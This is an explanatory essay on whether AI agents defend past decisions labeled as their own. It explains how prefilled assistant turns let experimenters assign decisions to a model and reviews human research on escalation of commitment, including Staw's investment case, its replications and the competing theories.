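# Does giving an AI agent ownership of past decisions make it defend them?

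## What it means for an AI agent to own a past decision

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action than its future prospects justify. Researchers have studied it in people since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns responsibility, specifically whether someone who made a bad decision puts more into it than someone who inherited it. More recently, the same question has come up for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task using tools such as a search engine, a code editor or an email account.

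Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built a search task that illustrates the question simply. An agent has to find out which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The people and places are fictional, so the agent has to search for the answer. The curator is Dagny Hollman, and the correct answer is Cobalt Laboratories. The agent starts with a record of searches along a trail that never connects to this answer, from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a firm named Meridian Analytics. In one version the record opens with "Here is the work you have done so far on this question". In the other, the same steps follow the sentence "A previous assistant worked on this question before you". The agent then has twelve tool calls. If it leaves the committee trail less readily in the first version, the label is the likely cause,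 because almost nothing else differs.

In both versions, the experimenters wrote those earlier searches, and the agent ran none of them. Whether that matters depends on what kind of past a language model can have.

### How a language model comes to have a past

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that software joins all the messages in a chat into one sequence for the model to continue. The software also adds markers to show which parts came from the user and which from the assistant, the role that the model fills.

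The model keeps no memory of the conversation between requests. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and developers continue a conversation by sending the earlier messages again. OpenAI and Anthropic now also offer to store the conversation on their servers, which saves developers some resending. The old messages still go into the model as input, though, and OpenAI still charges for them.

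Agents work the same way, with more steps. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model writes a structured request for a tool, such as a search query, inside an assistant turn. The developer's software runs the search, puts the result into a user message, and sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the assistant's turn and the new result. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools. An agent forty steps into a task therefore rereads a transcript of those steps each time it decides what to do next, and that transcript is its only record of them.

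Anyone who controls the software can edit that transcript. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude"; the developer can write them. OpenAI's reference page *Create a conversation* describes messages in the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", which may be false. An experimenter can therefore put a bad decision into an assistant turn, where the model's own decisions normally appear.

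Researchers often use the word prefill for any text inserted in this way, as if the model had written it. Anthropic uses it only for an unfinished assistant message at the very end of the conversation, which the model then continues. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject this narrower kind of prefill, but the interface still lets developers write earlier assistant turns. Even so, Xiao and Yu had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of part of their experiment because its safety layer blocked invented tool histories. An invented past can also differ from a real one even where the visible text matches, because a real turn may carry the model's reasoning, which an invented turn usually lacks.

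### Four ways to make a decision the model's own

Because the past is a document, experimenters can assign a decision to a model in several ways, and the ways are not equivalent.

In the simplest form, stated ownership, the text tells the model who made the earlier decision. The two Norwick wordings do this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) does too. It describes a past decision, gives evidence that it should have gone the other way, and attributes the decision either to the model or to an independent actor.

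Ownership by position requires no such statement, because the decision appears in the conversation as the model's own previous output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) places the same computer code either in an earlier assistant turn or in a user message, then has the model rate it.

Actual authorship, which researchers often call "on-policy", means that the model under test generated the decision. It depends on where the text came from, regardless of what the text says. Khullar and colleagues vary authorship separately from position by having models rate both their own code and code that other models wrote.

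A role with stakes goes further than any of these by having the model play a character whose job, money or reputation depends on the earlier decision. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) contains the most elaborate example. Its prompt casts the model as a vice-president of finance who has championed one division for over two decades. The division is in decline, and the character's stock options depend on it. The character is also going through a divorce and paying for a child's college tuition.

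The failing Norwick search could appear under each form as follows.

| Form of ownership | The agent's own plan | Someone else's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ownership | A note credits the committee searches to the agent | The same note credits them to a previous assistant |
| Ownership by position | The searches stand in assistant turns, as tool calls | The same searches stand in a user message, as a log |
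| Actual authorship | The tested model ran the searches itself | Another model ran them, and the experimenter copies its turns into the conversation |
| Role with stakes | The prompt describes a chief researcher whose job depends on the committee trail | The prompt describes a new hire who takes over the trail and has nothing riding on it |

These forms of ownership can easily occur separately. An invented assistant turn appears in the model's position in the conversation, although the model didn't write it. A model can also be shown its own code in a user message that says "another model wrote this", in which case it is the author but is told that it isn't.

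Many experiments combine several kinds of ownership. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a model answers a question about a city's latitude and later gets a chance to revise. The model did produce the first answer, the answer appears in the model's own turn, and the user's message adds "You can see above your original answer to the question". The contrasting condition replaces the answer with "xx". This comparison tests whether seeing its own answer affects the model, but not whether the same answer would carry less weight if it came from someone else.

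Barkett and colleagues replicated a classic business case. The "responsible" model allocates $10 million to one of two divisions, is later reminded of that choice, and is told that its continued employment depends on sound judgment. The comparison model plays a newly hired executive who inherits a predecessor's allocation. Any difference in how the two models behave could come from having made the original choice, from the reminder, or from the threat to the job.

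### Three things that "defending" can mean

Someone who defends a decision may carry on with it, speak well of it, or make excuses for it. Experiments on models usually measure only one of these.

The most direct way for an agent to defend a past decision is to continue the plan. In the Norwick task, the agent keeps its next searches on the organising committee. In an investment case, it gives money to the failing division, and in a question-and-answer test, it keeps its first answer.

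If the agent judges the plan too kindly, the bias will appear in its ratings. An experimenter might ask the agent to score the committee trail from 0 to 10 without asking it to search any further. If the score is higher under the "own" label, the label changed the judgment, but the experimenter still needs an outside standard to tell which score was right. Khullar and colleagues have one for part of their material, since code either passes the project's tests or fails them.

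An agent that explains a failure away is making a claim about what caused it. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures but blame the person when someone else fails in the same way, which social psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) examines this pattern in groups of AI agents that have to work out why a joint task went wrong. In the Norwick case, an agent with this bias would blame thin documents for its own wasted searches and poor judgment for its predecessor's.

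An agent could show any one of these without the others. It might drop the committee trail at once and still rate those searches as a sensible start. Or it might admit the plan was a mistake and then run the next committee search anyway. A study that finds no effect on continuing therefore leaves the other two questions unanswered.

### Why the owner should not change the next choice

The case against escalation rests on arithmetic. Suppose an agent is building a program to convert a company's old records, and a working program is worth $10,000. The company has spent $6,000 on design A, which is going badly. The company can finish A, start again with design B, or stop.

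| Option | Cost still to pay | Chance of success | Expected gain from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish design A | $4,000 | 30% | 0.3 × $10,000 − $4,000 = −$1,000 |
| Start design B | $5,000 | 80% | 0.8 × $10,000 − $5,000 = +$3,000 |
| Stop | $0 | none | $0 |

Design B is the best choice. The $6,000 is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Subtracting it from every row gives −$7,000, −$3,000 and −$6,000, and B still leads A by $4,000. Who chose design A does not affect the calculation. An agent that picks B after a predecessor's mistake but A after its own has made an error in one of the two cases.

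This holds only when the information is the same, and among people it often isn't. An engineer who chose A after a private trial may have good reason to put its chances above 30%. A would need a chance above 70% to beat B, which is possible in principle. The engineer may also be able to finish A more cheaply than a newcomer could. At a remaining cost of $1,000, A would be worth $2,000, which is much closer to B's value but still below it. So when the person who made a decision sticks with it longer than a successor would, some of that difference may be reasonable.

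A model in the Norwick experiment has much less excuse for treating the search differently when it is labeled as its own. Both versions contain the same steps, and the model has no memory of the search outside the text. The label might still be informative, for instance if the model has grounds to think its own searches are more careful than an unknown assistant's. I expect this to matter little when the record shows that the search was making no progress.

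Stakes, by contrast, change the payoffs. Suppose the prompt adds that the character loses a $5,000 bonus if the company abandons design A. For the character, B is now worth −$2,000 and stopping −$5,000, while A remains at −$1,000. Finishing A is now the best choice for the character, though still a bad one for the company. The vice-president in the study by Barkett and colleagues, whose stock options depend on the failing division, is in a similar position. A model that gives that division more money may be escalating, or it may be accurately playing a self-interested character.

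### The ideal comparison

The cleanest test keeps the question, the tools, the remaining budget and the record of past steps fixed, and changes only the owner. It does so once after bad results and once after good ones:

Ownership effect after bad results = rate of continuing (own, bad) − rate of continuing (other, bad)

Ownership effect after good results = rate of continuing (own, good) − rate of continuing (other, good)

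In a hypothetical experiment, an agent continues a plan after bad results in 60% of runs when the plan is its own and in 40% when it is someone else's, a gap of 20 percentage points. After good results the rates are 90% and 85%, a gap of 5. Self-justification means defending or continuing an earlier decision to make it look right to oneself or others. It predicts this pattern, since a successful decision doesn't need defending. If both gaps were 20 points, a general preference for its own plans would explain them just as well. The gap after good results is harder to interpret, though, because the agent already continues someone else's plan in 85% of runs, so ownership can add at most 15 points.

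The same subtraction works for ratings, using the average score instead of the rate of continuing, and for blame, using the share of excuses.

Existing studies include parts of this design. Xiao and Yu count a switch when at least one search returns mostly documents from the productive trail. For each task, they subtract the switching rate under the "your session" wording from the rate under the "previous assistant" wording. An agent that has not switched has continued, so this difference equals the rate of continuing under "your session" minus the rate under "previous assistant". But the plan in their task always fails, so they have no condition with good results. Barkett and colleagues test responsibility with both good and bad results, but their responsible executive also has a job at risk.

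Holding the record fixed is difficult, and failing to do so can create the appearance of an ownership effect where none exists. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) gives an example from chains of agents that pass work along and then try to trace a fault to its source. In one set of runs with a GPT model, agents traced the fault correctly 13.4% of the time when it began in their own company's part of the chain, and 44.3% of the time when it began in another's. This gap came from the agents' positions in the chain rather than from protecting their own company. Agents in the company at fault were closer to the point where the fault entered, and an agent at that point sees the fault arrive in its incoming material and naturally blames someone further up. In chains with no company boundary, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on position alone. With position held fixed, the company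 made no difference.

Persistence without a comparison is even weaker evidence. Suppose an agent reads ten failed committee searches in its own turns and stays with the committee in 80% of runs. It may be handling a long transcript badly, or continuing the pattern in the text, which it might do no matter whose searches they were. It may also be following instructions, since the user's message in this version of the task ends with "Continue your investigation from where you left off". Some of psychologists' competing theories of why people persist do not involve ownership either.

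Xiao and Yu test the first possibility with a neutral history of ten searches about unrelated documents, in the same form and within 5% of the same length. If agents switch less after the dead-end history than after the neutral one, length cannot be the reason. This comparison still cannot show an effect of ownership, because both histories appear in the agent's own turns. Testing for that effect requires the version with the previous assistant. If the agent stays with the committee in 80% of runs there too, then whose plan it was made no difference to how long the agent kept at it.

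## Psychological theories of why people defend their own decisions

Some theories of why people stick with a failing plan depend on who chose it, and others don't. Suppose the record-conversion program from earlier has already spent $6,000 on design A, which is going badly. The owner chose A. The adviser had no part in the choice, arrives after the bad news, and sees the same figures. Each theory below gives a reason why the owner might keep paying for A, but their predictions for the adviser differ.

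### Self-justification

The best-known explanation grew out of Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. He proposed that people feel discomfort when their behavior contradicts their beliefs. According to the summary of the theory in *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008), people can't easily change what they have already done, so they change the belief. For example, someone who has worked hard at an unpleasant task may come to think better of it.

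Later researchers narrowed the theory to actions that people choose freely. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, traces this change to work by Brehm and Cohen in 1962. For example, a student who freely agrees to write an essay against their own opinion still feels discomfort afterward, because they can't explain the contradiction by saying that a teacher ordered it. By 1976, Wicklund and Brehm had made this a strict condition, writing that people reduce dissonance only when "personal responsibility" has brought the conflicting elements together (quoted in Greenwald and Ronis, 1978).

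Researchers still disagreed about why responsibility matters. Cooper and Fazio held that the discomfort comes from feeling responsible for a bad outcome. Aronson thought it comes from violating an important part of one's self-image. *Taking a Closer Look* defends Aronson's version and argues that responsibility and bad outcomes explain little unless self-image is involved. The two theories differ about an owner who never expected to be good at choosing designs. That owner is just as responsible for the wasted $6,000, so Cooper and Fazio's theory predicts discomfort. Aronson's does not, because the failure contradicts nothing the owner believed about themselves.

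In the 1970s Barry Staw applied these ideas to investment. Besides changing an opinion, an investor whose choice has gone wrong can put in more money to try to turn the project around and show that the original choice was sound. According to this theory, the owner of design A chose it freely, so a bad result is a threat ("I am not as competent as I thought"), and the owner responds by putting another $4,000 into the same design. An adviser who didn't make the choice faces no such threat. In 1976 Staw reported that responsibility led to extra investment mainly after bad results, as the theory predicts.

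Sivanathan and colleagues tested whether a threatened self-image drives the extra investment. If it does, people should invest less once they feel better about themselves for an unrelated reason, such as a value they care about, and more after praise for the ability that has just failed. For example, a manager who made a bad hire and then hears how much everyone trusts their judgment of candidates is reminded of the standard they missed. The experiments found both effects. This is good evidence for self-justification in particular, because rival theories give no obvious reason why the effect of a boost to self-image should depend on whether it concerns the failed ability.

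### Self-perception

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains many of the same findings without assuming that people feel discomfort. Bem proposed that people learn what they think partly by observing what they do. When a person's inner cues are weak, Bem wrote, that person is "functionally in the same position as an outside observer". An owner who no longer remembers the reasons for choosing design A may reason, "I chose it, so I must have thought it was good." The adviser can infer from the same choice that the owner liked A, but made no choice that would suggest their own opinion of it.

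On this account, an owner should rate A more highly than an adviser would even when the results are good, as long as there is room for a higher rating. A clear memory of having doubted A should weaken the effect.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) doubted that people keep investing because they have concluded that they are the sort of person who continues that investment. This is a fair objection to the claim that people infer their character from their past decisions, but it has less force against the more modest claim that they infer they must have had good reasons.

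Researchers have found it very hard to separate self-perception from dissonance by experiment. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, examined two attempts. In both, students agreed to write an essay opposing student control of the curriculum, and the experimenters made some of them think about their original opinion. They reasoned that this would produce more opinion change under dissonance theory, because it would sharpen the contradiction, but less under self-perception theory, because it would supply a strong inner cue. The results of one experiment favored self-perception, and those of the other favored dissonance.

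Greenwald objected that either theory could have made either prediction. A dissonance theorist could say that an opinion people have just thought about is harder to change. A self-perception theorist could say that a reminder of one's old opinion makes the contrary essay seem to reveal more about what one thinks now. Greenwald's example was a protester carrying a sign in favor of abortion rights. An observer who learns that the protester is a priest long known for opposing abortion may conclude that the priest now holds the new view especially strongly. Greenwald concluded that no measurement of people's opinions could decide between the theories, though physiological measurements might count against dissonance theory, because it says people also experience an unpleasant state.

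### Losses and waste

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Losing $10,000 therefore feels less than twice as bad as losing $5,000. Someone already well into a loss would feel little extra pain from losing more and a lot of relief from getting back to zero.

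Design A shows how this can reverse a decision. As a simple stand-in for the theory's value curve, let the pain of a loss equal the square root of its size in thousands of dollars. An owner who counts from before the company spent anything sees these options:

| Option | Possible final results | Average result | Felt value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lose $6,000 for certain | −$6,000 | −√6 = −2.45 |
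| Finish design A | 30%: break even; 70%: lose $10,000 | −$7,000 | 0.7 × −√10 = −2.21 |
| Start design B | 80%: lose $1,000; 20%: lose $11,000 | −$3,000 | 0.8 × −√1 + 0.2 × −√11 = −1.46 |

Finishing A costs $1,000 more on average than stopping, yet it feels better because only finishing offers a chance to break even. If the owner writes off the $6,000 and counts from today, stopping feels better. Finishing A then means a 30% chance of gaining $6,000 and a 70% chance of losing $4,000. Its felt value is about −0.67, using the same curve for gains, while stopping is worth zero. Arkes and Blumer note that another part of prospect theory also favors finishing, because people give extra weight to losses that are certain, and stopping makes the loss certain.

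According to prospect theory, people take more risks when they see their choice as a way to avoid a loss, but this gives them no particular reason to take those risks on the plan that failed. The theory can therefore only partly explain the results of experiments where people divide new money between a failing division and another one. If investing in either division could recover the loss, something else must explain why people favor the failing one.

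Researchers disagree about whether the adviser also judges results against the position before the loss. In the simplest reading, it does not matter who caused the loss, so an adviser looking at the same figures should take the same risks as the owner. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) describes a narrower version in which only people responsible for the decision see the bad result as a loss. That version, like self-justification, predicts that the owner will persist longer than the adviser. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by describing the outcomes to both people in the same way, either as losses or as savings. If the owner still persists longer, the loss frame is not the whole explanation. *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions* (Morgan and Hansen, 2006) removed such differences in framing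 and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better than self-justification did.

Arkes and Blumer accept the prospect theory account but think it doesn't explain why a sure loss is so hard to take. They suggest that people don't want to appear wasteful. In 1981 Senator Denton defended an unfinished waterway on these grounds, saying that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

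One of their examples has very little to do with ownership of a mistake. You buy a frozen dinner on sale for $3, then invite a friend over and have to pay $5 for an identical one. After you heat both, the friend cancels, and you can eat only one and must throw the other away. The dinners are the same and the money is already spent, so the price should not matter. Most of the 89 students who answered had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only two chose the $3 one. The buyer has no foolish choice to defend, but throwing away the dinner that cost more seems more wasteful.

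Waste aversion also explains why paying for something makes people keener to use it, which dissonance theory doesn't predict. Suppose two friends have tickets to a football game, one free and one bought for $12, and a blizzard begins. Dissonance theory predicts that people who suffer through the storm will enjoy the game more, but as Arkes and Blumer note, it doesn't predict which friend will be keener to set out. Waste aversion predicts that it will be the friend who paid, because staying home would waste the $12.

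An adviser can also dislike waste, so this theory predicts that both the adviser and the decision-maker will persist. Arkes and Blumer expected people to persist more when the money or the original decision was their own. They found this difference in a story about an airline but not in one about ski trips. It would count against the theory if people persisted just as much with plans on which nobody had yet spent anything.

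### Liking the option from the start

An owner may put more into design A simply because they always liked it more. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who choose an option usually prefer it. Only some of the people who inherit it would have chosen it themselves.

If owners chose a division because they already preferred it, they may give it more money than newcomers do even if ownership has no effect. Suppose that people who prefer the failing division give it $12 million of the new money, and people who prefer the other division give the failing one $8 million. All the owners prefer the division they chose, so they give it an average of $12 million. If half the newcomers share that preference, the newcomers' average is $10 million. The $2 million difference looks like self-justification, but it comes entirely from preference,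 because newcomers who prefer the failing division also give it $12 million.

Comparing owners with newcomers who have the same preference tests whether responsibility has an effect of its own. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made this comparison and found that responsibility added nothing. A later review by Sleesman and colleagues, as reported in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), found only a small effect of preference, too small to account for the whole effect of responsibility. The review also found no difference in escalation between studies in which people really made the first decision and studies that merely assigned it to them. This is hard to explain by preference, because people don't necessarily like a decision that an experimenter has assigned to them. It is also hard to explain by self-justification, since real responsibility ought to matter more than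 being told that one is responsible.

Preference may also affect how people read new evidence. Schultze and colleagues argue that an owner who wants to be fair can easily ask for reports on both sides, but will find it much harder to notice that they are giving the favorable ones more credit. Their experiments found that people responsible for a decision were biased in how they evaluated information, but found no such bias in which information they looked for. An owner could therefore ask for the right documents about design A and still be too optimistic about it after reading them.

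### Reputation and private knowledge

Sticking with a plan can also impress other people. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022) found that observers entrusted more money to people who had escalated their commitment. An owner who abandons design A may look unreliable to colleagues and clients. The adviser never promised to build it, so they can recommend stopping with little damage to their reputation, and may even seem to have good judgment.

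If people defend their decisions to protect their reputation, they should persist less when nobody will find out. Dorison and colleagues found that people escalated equally in public and in private. They suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards and follow them even when alone. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, and an absorbed standard of reliability is not very different from a self-image.

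Some persistence may not be an error. *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?* argues that many apparent sunk-cost mistakes can be explained as part of a learning strategy. An owner can also persist rationally because they have private information, such as the result of the engineer's trial of design A.

Suppose design A is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Before choosing it, the owner ran a private trial and got a result that is three times as likely if A is sound. Later, a bad progress report arrives that is four times as likely if A is unsound. For the owner, the odds that A is sound are now 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. The adviser has seen only the report and puts the odds at 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. Both have reasoned correctly. If the owner has forgotten the trial but remembers choosing carefully, the choice itself is still some evidence for A.

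Now suppose the report had been good, and four times as likely if A is sound as if it isn't. The owner would then put the chance that A is sound at 92%, and the adviser would put it at 80%. The gap between them is 12 percentage points after good news, compared with 23 after bad news. Private information alone can therefore produce a larger gap after failure, which is supposed to be a sign of self-justification. If an experiment gives the adviser everything the owner knew and the gap remains, private information can't explain it.

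### The predictions side by side

| Theory | Owner after bad results | Adviser with the same figures | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Persists to show that the choice was right | Feels no need to defend it | Owners persist no longer than advisers after failure |
| Self-perception | Infers from the choice that the plan is good | Has no choice of their own to learn from | Owners favor the plan just as much when they clearly remember doubting it |
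| Prospect theory | Takes risks to escape the loss | Does the same, if the adviser also sees a loss | The two differ even when both see the same loss |
| Waste aversion | Persists so that past spending isn't wasted | Also persists, perhaps less | People persist as much when nothing has been spent |
| Prior preference | Persists because they liked the plan already | Persists if they like it too | The two differ even when they like the plan equally |
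| Reputation | Persists to look reliable | Can stop at little cost | Owners persist as much when nobody will know |
| Rational carry-over | Persists if they have good private information | Persists less until they learn it | The two differ even when both know everything |

A person can have several of these reasons at once. An owner may like design A, hate waste and want to avoid embarrassment, so evidence for one theory rarely rules out the others.

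### What each theory would need from a language model

Self-justification could explain why a model defends its decisions only if the model has something like a self-image that a bad result could threaten. An experimenter could test this by adapting the study by Sivanathan and colleagues, praising the model for an unrelated skill in one condition and for its judgment in another. Greenwald thought physiological evidence might help, but a model has no body to measure. Concern for reputation would require an audience, which a model usually has because someone reads its replies. An experimenter could test this explanation by comparing a prompt in which the user will see whether the model changed course with one in which nobody will.

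Other theories require fewer assumptions about the agent. Prospect theory and waste aversion require only that a model is told about money already lost and tends to respond as people do. The effect could be just as strong when the model advises on someone else's project. Self-perception theory applies when an agent has a record of its past behavior and few other cues about the reasons for it. An agent that knows its earlier steps only by rereading a transcript seems to fit that description rather well.

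If prior preference explains the defense, the effect should be larger when the model actually made the decision than when an experimenter wrote it into an assistant turn (a prefill), because the model might never have made the prefilled choice. The experimenter can also ask the model in a separate conversation which option it prefers. Rational carry-over would require information that is missing from the visible record, such as reasoning that the model produced before it chose and can still draw on.

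A model might also defend its decisions without any of these causes. It was trained to continue human text, which includes many accounts of executives who back failing projects and experts who won't admit mistakes, and it could reproduce that behavior whenever a prompt resembles one of them. This imitation should be stronger when the prompt describes a vice-president with a failing division than when it shows a plain log of searches labeled "your work". To separate imitation from the effect of the stock options in the study by Barkett and colleagues, an experimenter would have to test a vice-president who has the same stock options and the same divorce but inherited the division last week.

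## Experiments on people who did or did not make the first decision

Most experiments on ownership and escalation are based on one that Barry Staw published in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Barkett and colleagues adapted its business case for a language model. Later attempts to reproduce Staw's result in people have been less successful than its fame suggests.

### Staw's investment case

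Staw's participants were 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, according to *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025). Each student played a financial executive at a fictional company whose profits were falling. For students in the high-responsibility group, the scenario began in 1967. They read ten years of sales and earnings figures, then gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products.

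The story then moved to 1972. Half of these students learned that their division had returned to profit while the other had sunk further into loss, and the other half learned the reverse. Staw assigned the results at random, so they didn't depend on how well anyone had chosen. Each student then divided $20 million between the divisions in any proportion. The low-responsibility group started the story in 1972. They read that another executive had made the 1967 decision, saw how it had turned out, and divided the same $20 million.

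These are the average amounts that went to the division with the original investment:

| Who made the first decision | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| Another executive | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |
| Ownership effect | $3.6 million | $0.8 million |

Staw's argument is based on the bottom row. After bad results, people who had made the first decision gave the division $3.6 million more than people who had not, but after good results they gave only $0.8 million more. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other, and it is the pattern we would expect from self-justification. Even the people who had chosen a successful division gave it less than half of the money, so the difference after good results was not small because they had no more to give.

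That last figure is odd, though, because one might expect people to favor the division that was making money. The students may have thought that a struggling division needed research more than a healthy one did, and the newcomers leaned slightly the same way. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, point out that the case doesn't contain enough information to determine which division to fund, and that a sensible executive could justify either choice. So Staw's owners weren't demonstrably wrong to put $13 million into the failing division, but we still need to explain why newcomers with the same figures put in $3.6 million less.

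Besides choosing a division, the owners put their names on every page of the case materials, as Barkett and colleagues note, and wrote a short justification of their choice. The newcomers had no choice to justify, so some of the difference could come from having argued for a division in writing.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Singer and Singer (1986) tested only people who had made a first decision that went badly, the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation. They observed no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 participants put an average of 46% of the new money into their failing division, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

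Armstrong and colleagues obtained the original materials from Staw and changed the subject from research to advertising, and later to product design. Across seven comparisons with 365 students, people put an average of 54.1% of the new money into their first choice when it had failed and 55.2% when it had succeeded. In Staw's experiment, the share was almost 19 percentage points higher when the first choice had failed.

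Every student in these seven comparisons had made the first decision, so the experiments can't show how newcomers would have behaved. They do undermine the claim that owners invest more in a failure than in a success. The timescale might have mattered, since research takes longer to pay off than advertising and an early loss is weaker evidence against it. Armstrong and colleagues tried to test this by presenting quarterly instead of yearly results, but found no reliable difference.

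Armstrong and colleagues report that Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, also failed to find the bias, this time in a decision about selling expenses. Barton and colleagues suspected that their participants, who all came from one organization, were too familiar with this kind of decision. Experience may protect people from escalating, or at least help them understand the figures better.

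*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) is the most direct test of ownership among these replications. The researchers translated Staw's case into Polish and kept both groups, people who had made the first decision and people who had not. After they removed people who had rushed through the survey or taken far too long, 365 remained, about 50% more than Staw had. Responsibility for the first decision made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did its combination with bad results (p = 0.70). People gave more money to whichever division was doing better. Białek and colleagues describe this preference as consistent with Staw's findings, but he found the opposite.

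Their sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fairly small overall effect of responsibility. The interaction is harder to detect, because it is a difference between two differences and each of the four groups contains only about 90 people. Even so, an effect as large as Staw's should have been at least partly visible in the data. Lack of motivation doesn't seem to explain its absence either. Only 40 people split the money evenly, as bored participants might, and removing them hardly changed the results.

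Białek and colleagues made one deliberate change to Staw's experiment. They dropped the written justification, partly because explaining a choice helps people remember the information behind it. If writing the justification produced Staw's effect, dropping it would explain why they failed to reproduce the effect. But Armstrong and colleagues kept a version of this step, and their participants who had made the first decision still didn't favor failing divisions.

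Other results are more favorable to Staw. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment in which Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman found the responsibility effect in personnel decisions. The 2025 replication, whose researchers registered their methods and analysis in advance, reports "partial support" for Staw's findings on responsibility. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure, which is the Polish experiment. Culture may also matter. Białek and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Pedell, Rötzel and Seethamraju in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants didn't.

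Sleesman and colleagues concluded in a 2012 meta-analysis that responsibility does increase escalation. Their pooled result covers far more people and a wider range of tasks than any one replication, but it has the weaknesses of the underlying studies, most of which used imaginary money. The average effect is probably real in some settings, though Staw's own case seems a rather unreliable way to produce it.

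### Separating responsibility from preference

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues traced the responsibility effect to prior preference in two studies. People decided how to reinvest hypothetical money in the first study and whether to stick with a strategy for a task in the second.

Johannes Doerflinger and colleagues, the University of Konstanz psychologists who wrote that summary, then tested the idea with real money. They built a computer game based on Texas hold'em poker. The player and the computer each have two cards, and up to five shared cards count toward both hands. Before each shared card appears, the player either invests points to see it or quits and keeps the remaining points. A player who stays to the end and wins gets back twice the points invested. The points determine a cash bonus of up to about 8 euros.

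In poker, the visible cards determine the chance of losing. Unlike in Staw's case, experimenters can therefore compare an owner and a newcomer who face the same odds, and tell who is making a mistake.

In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each. They made every decision in half of the rounds. In the other half, they took over after the computer had paid for one to four cards. People were more likely to keep paying when they had made the earlier payments themselves. The regression coefficients that Doerflinger and colleagues report imply that with an 80% chance of losing and one card already paid for, a typical player would pay again about 86% of the time after their own payment and 76% of the time after the computer's. With a 20% chance of losing, both figures are close to 100%, so ownership could make little difference.

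However, the players knew that the computer had paid at random, so they might have trusted its hands less, even when the odds were the same. They might also have preferred the hands they had chosen themselves. A second experiment, with 49 people who each played 150 rounds, addressed both possibilities.

Before the game began, the players looked at the opening position of every round and said whether they would invest in it. In a third of the rounds, they then made the first investment decision themselves. In another third, a computer adviser named "Random" made it by chance. In the remaining third, an adviser named "Maximize" invested only when the player was more likely to win or tie than to lose. If the first decision was to invest, a fourth shared card appeared, and the player had to choose whether to spend 100 points for the last one.

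A player who quits at this stage ends with 100 points. A player who stays gets 300 points for a win and nothing for a loss, so staying yields an average of 300 × (1 − the chance of losing) points, ignoring rare ties. The two options are equal when the chance of losing is two-thirds, and quitting is better above that. With an 80% chance of losing, staying yields an average of only 60 points, 40 fewer than quitting.

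The coefficients from this experiment imply the following rates of staying in such a losing position:

| Who made the first investment | Player had said they would invest | Player had said they wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 65% | 60% |
| The "Maximize" adviser | 49% | 39% |
| The "Random" adviser | 44% | 24% |

Preference clearly matters, since every figure in the left column is higher than the one beside it. Ownership matters too, because players stayed with their own losing hands more often than with losing hands from an adviser they knew made good decisions, even after controlling for their stated preferences. In a third, preregistered experiment, responsibility and preference again had separate effects. People also invested more when the game described outcomes as losses instead of gains.

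This is stronger evidence for an effect of ownership than anything in Staw's case, but the control for preference is imperfect. The players gave a yes-or-no preference before the game, and someone who had said no to a hand and later invested in it had presumably come to like it in the meantime. So players liked the hands in their own rounds at the moment of investing, while they may have liked the advisers' hands only at the earlier point. A preference rating taken just before each first investment would be a better control.

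Other experiments with real consequences have had conflicting results. Doerflinger and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Kirby and Davis in which people solved anagrams for a simulated company and invested more in a failing strategy if they had chosen it. The profits supposedly bought raffle tickets, but everyone received the same number, and the experimenters had invented the bad news about the strategy. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral used real incentives in 2020 and found no effect of responsibility. People in their study made the first investment without knowing its cost or chance of success. Doerflinger and colleagues suggest that a decision made with so little information may not feel like one's own judgment.

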